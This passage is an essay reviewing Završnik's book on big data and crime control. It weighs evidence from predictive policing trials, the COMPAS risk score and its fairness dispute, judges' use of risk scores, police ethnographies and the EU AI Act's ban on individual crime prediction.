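*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), by George Mohler and six colleagues, reports the most favourable result. The trials took place in three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, the researchers chose at random each day whether officers received boxes from the algorithm or from a crime analyst. Across the two sites, the algorithm anticipated between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Los Angeles patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols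 that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Mohler and his co-author Brantingham had founded PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the result. The random assignment still makes it hard to dismiss. The trials also answer a question that Završnik's attack on "the end of theory" left open, by showing that an algorithm using incomplete records could predict crime better than an experienced analyst.

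Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood found no such benefit in their RAND report, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). For seven months in 2012, three districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, received forecasts of property crime while three control districts continued as before. Property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with forecasts. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Commanders also used the forecasts in different ways and neglected the joint planning that the design required, so the trial is weak evidence of what others could have achieved with the forecasts.

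The two results fit Wilson's caveat that outcomes are likely to be "highly contingent, both organizationally and geographically". In Los Angeles, officers received a few small boxes on a map and instructions to visit them, whereas in Shreveport commanders received a forecast and had to decide how to use it. Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018, saying that it predicted well but that the force could not easily show it had reduced crime. Marciniak heard of other British trials that ended when the money for extra patrols ran out, or that never had enough data to produce a forecast.

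Forecasts about people have done worse. Završnik describes Chicago's "heat list" of about 400 residents whom the police thought most likely to be involved in violence, often because of whom they knew rather than anything they had done. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood studied it in 2016 and found that people on the list were no less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one. This is closer to the evidence missing from Završnik's living labs, since a calculation seems to have changed how the police treated particular people. Chicago, Los Angeles and New Orleans have dropped their early systems of this kind. Wilson attributes this to civil rights concerns, ineffectiveness and the difficulty of maintaining the systems.

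Place forecasts still appeal to police and governments, although the best-known brand is gone. PredPol became Geolitica in 2021, marketed mainly for patrol management, and closed at the end of 2023. By 2025, according to Wilson, forecasting was often one component of a larger cloud platform that also handled body cameras, number plates and other databases. These platforms fit Wilson and Andrejevic's expectation that data collection would keep expanding better than PredPol did. In 2025 Amnesty International counted 32 police forces in the United Kingdom that had used place forecasts and 11 that had used forecasts about individuals. The same year, the British government announced a real-time map to predict crime across England and Wales by 2030, and in January 2026 it proposed a national centre for AI in policing.

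### Criminal history and race

Courts and parole boards used statistics long before big data. In *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, Ugwudike names the sociologist Ernest Burgess as a forerunner. In 1928 Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors and showed that those with more favourable factors broke parole less often. Modern risk assessment instruments similarly estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend or miss court.

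Završnik's second chapter, on algorithmic crime control, covers the use of algorithmic tools in bail, sentencing and parole. He discusses the same three stages in *Algoritmično nadzorstvo*, where his most detailed example is Philadelphia's probation service, which has 295 staff for nearly 50,000 people, or about 170 each. An algorithm, first built using 100,000 closed cases and 36 factors, classifies people as low, medium or high risk before they leave prison. An officer may supervise up to 400 low-risk people but only 50 high-risk ones. Past offences predicted risk poorly, while sex, age at first offence and the time between offences were better predictors.

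This is one of the easier uses to defend, because an overstretched service must neglect some people and the score does not keep anyone in prison. Završnik's objections apply more strongly to sentencing. Even if 80 per cent of the people in one postcode were involved in crime, he writes, it would not follow that a particular resident was. He also argues that only a human can recognise the unusual case. A program that learns from its mistakes will handle later cases of that kind better, but only after it has misjudged one. He sees "automated justice", in which algorithms replace or steer human decisions in criminal cases, as part of a wider move from democracy to "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. "Algocracy" overstates the situation in Philadelphia, where elected officials could change the thresholds or abolish the tool.

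Criminal history can act as a proxy for race in risk scores. Two men may use the same illegal drug equally often, yet one has three arrests because he lives where police stop people every day, while the other has none because police rarely stop people where he lives. A tool that counts arrests gives the first man a higher score. If the heavily policed district is also mostly Black, the score partly reflects race, even though the designers left race out. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Završnik cites, made this argument about American risk tools in *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2015). Removing criminal history would make the score less of a proxy for race, but would also remove information that helps predict reoffending. Judges relied on criminal history before they had risk scores, so the tools did not introduce this problem, though they may make it more uniform.

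In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool, had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for either group.

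Both can be right. In a hypothetical example, police later rearrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 20 of the 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60 per cent of those flagged in each group are rearrested. The tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested, or 40 per cent, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 per cent. As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise the accuracy of its flags, the rate at which it wrongly flags people and the rate at which it wrongly clears them. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and rearrest rates themselves depend partly on where the police look.

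The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS in the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his score before sentencing him. The court allowed such scores but required a warning to accompany them, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017). Judges learn from the warning, among other things, that the formula is a trade secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned its treatment of minorities. They cannot tell from it in which direction a score may be wrong, or by how much.

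### Two kinds of subjectivity

In their chapter on the courtroom, Katja Šugman Stubbs and Mojca Plesničar argue that criminal law should not try to eliminate the human element, although a tool that removes the judge's personal views may seem attractive even if it makes mistakes. They distinguish harmful subjectivity, which courts should prevent, from constructive subjectivity, which improves decisions. In a later Slovenian article that cites the chapter, Šugman Stubbs and Plesničar (2020) explain that whether a judge's reaction is constructive depends on the value behind it. A judge who follows the trial more closely out of anger at a defendant's cruelty acts on a value that is also part of the law, while one who is angry because the defendant is Roma or resembles the judge's hated father does not. The judge must also express the feeling properly, without shouting at the defendant or exceeding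 the usual sentence.

Personal experience can also correct a court's understanding of the facts. At training workshops, Šugman Stubbs and a colleague presented Slovenian judges with the case of a driver who had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Most thought the story was made up, until one judge admitted that she had done the same in her first year of driving.

In another of their examples, which is harder to classify, prosecutors thought that one judge gave much heavier sentences for burglary than her colleagues, and later learned that she had been burgled herself. The law values protection from burglary, so the value behind her severity passes the test. Her sentences fail only the second condition, that a sentence should fit the usual practice, and a database of sentences could show this more reliably than courtroom gossip. The two authors also concede that judges are often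 unaware of their values and present them as legal reasoning, which makes the test difficult for anyone else to apply.

They treat sentencing tables as a precedent for automation. The American federal table lists the seriousness of the offence down one side and the offender's criminal history across the top, and each cell gives a range in months. Legislators hoped that similar offenders would receive similar sentences. In the abstract of her conference talk, *The alluring promise of objectivity*, Plesničar (2017) calls it an understatement to say that the tables did not quite keep their promise. Much of the discretion moved from judges to prosecutors, whose choice of charge helped determine the cell. The tables could also apply an unjust rule consistently, as when federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine.

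Plesničar does not reject algorithms, however. In the talk, she suggested that combining technological accuracy with human empathy could improve decisions and restore public trust, and that reformers could use the tools to make punishment more humane. She is more open to them than Završnik, whose *Algorithmic justice* (2021) still describes the new tools as "abolishing subjectivity and case-specific narratives".

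### Better predictions and what judges do with them

The strongest evidence for the algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jure Leskovec and three colleagues. Leskovec had presented early results to Završnik's project in 2015. The team used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a program to predict who would miss court based on age, current charge and criminal history.

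Such a comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Because lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, the team could take the people whom lenient judges had released and let the program choose which of them to jail as well, until it matched the strict judges' jailing rate. The program's choices prevented more missed hearings than the strict judges' did. In a wider simulation, the team estimated that the program could reduce missed hearings by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed hearings. It could do so while reducing racial disparities among those jailed.

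These large gains weaken any general claim that algorithms must make justice harsher or more discriminatory. In *Algoritmično nadzorstvo*, Završnik had already responded to the early results by asking whether judges consider something the program does not measure. That matters because the simulation treats a release as a mistake if the defendant then misses court, although a judge may have accepted the risk so that a mother could stay with her children. Two of the researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), later referred to the weaknesses of both algorithms and judges in the title *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*.

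The simulation did not test whether judges would follow the program. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines what happened when real judges in Virginia received scores for felony sentencing. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was judges' leniency towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long considered less culpable.

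This supports Šugman Stubbs and Plesničar better than anything in their own examples. The judges departed from the prediction because of a value the legal system recognises. A program that counted every such departure as an error would overstate how badly judges predict. It also undermines the idea that judges simply obey the machine. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, portrays judges as using scores partly to manage their own legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressures. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly considers the tools' performance together with judges' biases and how judges use the tools.

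The best test so far of whether a score improves a judge's decisions is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025). The judge received a pretrial risk score and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases, and neither in the rest. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and following them automatically would have made the decisions worse. The tool was a checklist of nine factors, much cruder than the program in the New York simulation. No court has yet tried that program in a comparable experiment.

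## The book's place in criminology and what followed

*Big Data, Crime and Social Control* belongs mainly to critical criminology, which studies whose interests criminal law and policing serve and treats crime as partly a political category. Legislators choose which harms to punish, and police forces, which never have enough staff to enforce every law, choose which offences to pursue. Writing in 2020, Završnik used the financial crisis as an example. Trading in bundles of bad mortgages cost many people their savings but was mistaken for bad luck, and predictive policing software did nothing to change that.

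This outlook explains why several contributors worry about too little policing as well as too much. In his Council of Europe slides, Završnik lists "underpolicing" next to "overpolicing", and he means neglected types of crime as well as neglected places. Pasquale's interest in tax evasion and Kanduč's in class come from the same concern. But Završnik also reports a counterexample in *Algoritmično nadzorstvo*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission searches investment advisers' records for warning signs of violations. Its inspectors used to check randomly chosen days or months, but they can now go through several years of data and know where to look before they arrive. Governments can therefore use prediction against financial crime as well as burglary, and if they seldom do, the reason is their priorities rather than the method.

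Završnik also draws on the sociologist David Garland, who showed how criminology developed as a science useful to the authorities that punish. Data analysis is now useful to them in a similar way. That history is a good reason to ask who commissioned a forecast, though a forecast that is useful to the police can still be accurate.

### Sorting and suspicion

The book's other main source is surveillance studies, which examines how organisations watch people and what they do with the results. Završnik borrows David Lyon's idea of social sorting, which means dividing people into categories and treating each differently. In his example, a data broker marks tenants who were refused a bank loan because they lived in a supposedly risky district. If an employer's software later uses the broker's list, it will probably reject applicants along racial lines, and it will be almost impossible to reconstruct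 why.

In 1988, the American sociologist Gary Marx wrote that new forms of surveillance in policing replaced suspicion of a particular person with "categorical suspicion", which falls on everyone in a group. Završnik has a similar worry about the "person of interest".

The nearest predecessor is *Automatic Justice?* (2015) by Amber Marks, Benjamin Bowling and Colman Keenan, whose subtitle, *Technology, Crime and Social Control*, is almost the title of Završnik's collection. In Završnik's summary, they argue that mathematical methods blur the lines between innocent, suspected, accused and convicted people, and between the stages of a case, from collecting and testing evidence to judging and punishing.

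A speed camera, for example, detects the offence and supplies the proof, and a fine can follow without any officer having suspected the driver. But speed cameras are much older than big data, and a driver can still contest the fine in court. The blurring does more harm when people don't know that a decision has been made about them, or what data it was based on, because then they can't contest it.

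### A friendly reception

Pika Šarf reviewed the book warmly in the Ljubljana criminology journal. She thought that writers on big data too often glorified it, and she praised the contributors for offering constructive criticism, which she considered rare in such books. She credited them with connecting law, criminology, sociology and psychology. She raised no objection to any chapter and ended by congratulating all the contributors. She was not an outsider, since by 2020 she had written about the same subject with Završnik and Plesničar.

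Her claim that criticism was rare was already doubtful in 2018. Pasquale had published *The Black Box Society* three years earlier, ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was well known, and Završnik himself cites many critics. The book was more unusual in bringing their arguments together for criminologists.

On Routledge's page for Završnik's collection, Kelly Gates, a communication scholar at the University of California San Diego, calls the book a "must-read". The endorsement is publicity, and Gates had earlier written about big data with Andrejevic, a contributor to the book. She also treats it as settled that predictive policing and algorithmic sentencing worsen racial and class discrimination, but the evidence supports this for some tools and not for others.

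Independent reviews of the book are scarce. Signs of it are easier to find among researchers working on the same problems, but those researchers form a small circle. In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese (2021) thank both Wilson and Završnik for their feedback and support, and Wilson recommends *Criminal Futures* as "a landmark study". At least one of Završnik's later collections received a review abroad, written in Croatian by Željko, who also singled out another collection, *Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights* (2023), which Završnik edited with Katja Simončič.

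### Watching the police use the software

The 2018 book relies mainly on theory and legal analysis. Two later books draw on years of observing police officers use data and describe very different kinds of policing.

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent five years studying the Los Angeles Police Department for *Predict and Surveil* (2021). In a review also titled *Predict and surveil*, La Fors reports Brayne's finding that any encounter with the department raised a person's chance of becoming a suspect. This was partly because of a programme called LASER, in which officers gave people points, including one for each contact with the police. Each stop therefore raised a person's score, which made another stop more likely. When Brayne asked whether the programme gave officers grounds to stop someone, one answered that it gave them "not the probable cause but the awareness".

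That answer is the best evidence so far for the modest version of Završnik's opening argument. The legal threshold for suspicion had not changed, but the score affected what officers did before they reached it. Brayne's findings also support Andrejevic's account of expanding data collection. The department combined public records with commercial ones, and some officers were unsure what the databases they searched contained. No one she interviewed could remember the data firm Palantir auditing the department's data analysis.

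Her account of power inside the police is more complicated than the book's, in which most contributors treat the police as the watchers. New technology also let managers watch their own officers, who resisted, partly through their union. The models threatened to make an experienced officer's knowledge less valuable, although La Fors thinks more research is needed to show how far software caused this. Kanduč's argument in the book about technology and workers could apply to patrol officers too.

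Egbert and Leese found predictive policing much less dramatic during three years of fieldwork in Germany and Switzerland. They describe a quiet Monday morning in a Swiss police station in 2016, when an officer loads the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, a program that marks areas where more are likely within 72 hours. The officer checks each alert against the underlying data and dismisses one because that burglary seems to stem from a troubled relationship and is unlikely to be part of a series. For the others, the officer writes short memos with maps and suggested measures, which go to the planners and then to local stations.

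This scene hardly fits the label "automated policing", under which Završnik had listed PRECOBS in his Council of Europe slides. The officer rejected the alert by working out what had probably happened and why. Završnik expected databases and algorithms to displace this kind of story about a case.

The two researchers also found that the programs they studied made little use of big data. The programs used simple models and few data points, and they forecast risky places instead of assessing people. A forecast didn't need to be true, only accurate enough to direct a patrol. It could fail at several points, since someone had to record the crime properly, check the result, draw the map, brief the patrol and find officers to send.

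Egbert and Leese agree with Wilson that predictive policing has a long history behind it and appeals to managers short of money. They contradict the book's more general picture of limitless data collection, at least for the police forces they visited. They also observe that profiling individuals has more support in the United States and other places with lenient data protection laws. If so, the legal limits that several contributors consider weak have made a difference in Europe.

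The difference may be shrinking. Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025) note in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* that the term "predictive policing" is past its heyday. The police platforms in their collection include Denmark's POL-INTEL, a local version of a product by Palantir, which also supplied the Los Angeles police.

### From algocracy to the defendant's rights

Završnik's later work also moved towards practice, though it began with his broadest idea, "algocracy". In *Algoritmično nadzorstvo* he takes the word from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, though the sociologist A. Aneesh had used it earlier for work organised through computer code. Završnik uses it to mean rule through algorithms by data companies and governments, sometimes together. In his account, they try to remove individuals from decisions because individuals bring uncertainty and may resist.

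Most of his evidence for this comes from outside criminal justice. For example, in 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, even when Norway's prime minister posted it, and restored it after protests. Another example is Ada, an algorithm that advised Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign on where to send the candidate and when to buy advertising. According to Završnik, Ada underestimated rural voters in the poorer industrial states. Ada is an odd example of rule by algorithm, because Clinton lost the election.

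The article ends by calling for algorithms open to inspection, privacy checks before anyone builds a system, and human reasoning placed above the calculation. The list in the next year's slides is more legal and includes the presumption of innocence, the right to question witnesses and the right to contest an automated decision. Završnik also worked with the Council of Europe on its 2018 ethical charter for artificial intelligence in courts, according to a biography published by IDSF, a digital security forum.

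In *Algorithmic justice*, published in the *European Journal of Criminology*, Završnik kept the book's main charge that algorithms blur legal boundaries and undercut safeguards. By 2020 he was also making a narrower and stronger argument about fair trials. The European Court of Human Rights accepts evidence from anonymous or absent witnesses only when there is a good reason and enough safeguards to make up for the defendant's disadvantage. Završnik proposed treating opaque risk scores the same way, so that defendants could examine the data and rules behind a score as they would question a witness.

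Završnik contrasted the *Loomis* ruling with a 2017 Kansas case, in which an appeal court held that John Walls should have seen the complete risk assessment that the trial court used to set his probation conditions. A defence lawyer can use this argument in court more easily than the concept of algocracy. Završnik overreached when he wrote that, under the EU's directive on police data, a judicial decision made entirely by an algorithm could never be legal. As he had just explained, the directive lets national law authorise automated decisions if that law provides safeguards.

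His tone towards the technology also softened. In 2020 he called the removal of human discretion a double-edged sword, because it can both reduce bias and create new injustice. In *Automating Crime Prevention, Surveillance, and Military Operations* (2021), Završnik and his co-editor Vasja Badalič extended the subject to autonomous weapons and set out to cover both the benefits and risks of automated systems.

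The largest change was in method. In a study that Slovenia's Supreme Court commissioned, Završnik, Briški and Plesničar (2024) held 14 focus groups and 19 interviews with 85 people who work in or use the country's courts. They heard about computers too old to open attachments and a judge who insisted on printed copies of electronic files. One junior judge complained that recording a hearing produced a 100-page transcript where dictation would have produced five pages. Under the old system of dictation, the judge summarised each statement aloud for the typist, which could distort the statement but helped the judge think through the case.

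Participants could discuss artificial intelligence only hypothetically, because the courts used so little of it. Six years after Završnik described criminal justice as "on the brink" of automated decisions, courts in his own country were still struggling with electronic files. The study covers people's experiences, not measured delays or costs, and official bodies helped to form some of the groups. But it describes what happens when a court installs new technology, which the 2018 book mostly does not. For example, deaf and hard-of-hearing people were looking forward to transcription software that a court had tested to save typists' time, because it could help them take part in hearings.

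Završnik and colleagues still reject the idea that data need no interpretation and still criticise treating every social problem as a technical one. But they also write that new tools could expose differences between courts and help to open the "black box" of human decision-making. In 2017, Završnik reported that researchers had found COMPAS racially biased. In the 2024 article, he and his colleagues explain that whether it counts as biased depends on which definition of fairness one uses.

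Završnik also wrote the entry on big data for De Gruyter's 2025 handbook of digital criminology. In *Agency*, her entry in the same handbook, Krasmann locates the problem differently from his early work. She accepts that predictive policing tends to create a feedback loop, but attributes the "usual suspects" to the people who choose the data and interpret the results, not to the logic of the algorithm.

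### The EU's ban on predicting individual crime

In *Automating Injustice* (2021), the campaign group Fair Trials demanded that governments ban predictive, profiling and risk assessment systems in criminal justice altogether, arguing that no set of safeguards would be enough. The EU adopted a narrower ban in 2024. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids companies to sell, and police to use, an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of what such a prediction might use.

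The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies, including the police.

Because of the word "solely", police may still use a system to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Forecasts of where crime will happen are also generally lawful, because they don't assess a particular person. Under these rules, a list like Chicago's, which relied heavily on whom people knew, would probably be illegal. A score like the one in Los Angeles is a harder case, since it also used criminal records and officers reviewed the results. Police could keep using the burglary maps that Egbert and Leese saw in Germany.

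Many of the remaining tools that assess individuals, including those that estimate reoffending, are classed as high-risk under the Act. Their makers and users must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

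Article 5's rule on crime prediction addresses the plainest form of Završnik's worry about the presumption of innocence, in which a calculation alone makes someone a target. It does little about the feedback loop in forecasts of where crime will occur, and it does not limit how much data the police or companies collect. It also relies heavily on human judgment, although the American trials found that people shown a score do not reliably make better decisions.

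Defendants also need a way to challenge a score that the law permits. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* proposes developing standards for defence rights at EU level, building them into the technology and leaving national authorities to enforce them. The Act provides a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision. Završnik asked for more in 2020, when he wanted defendants to be able to examine the data and the formula.
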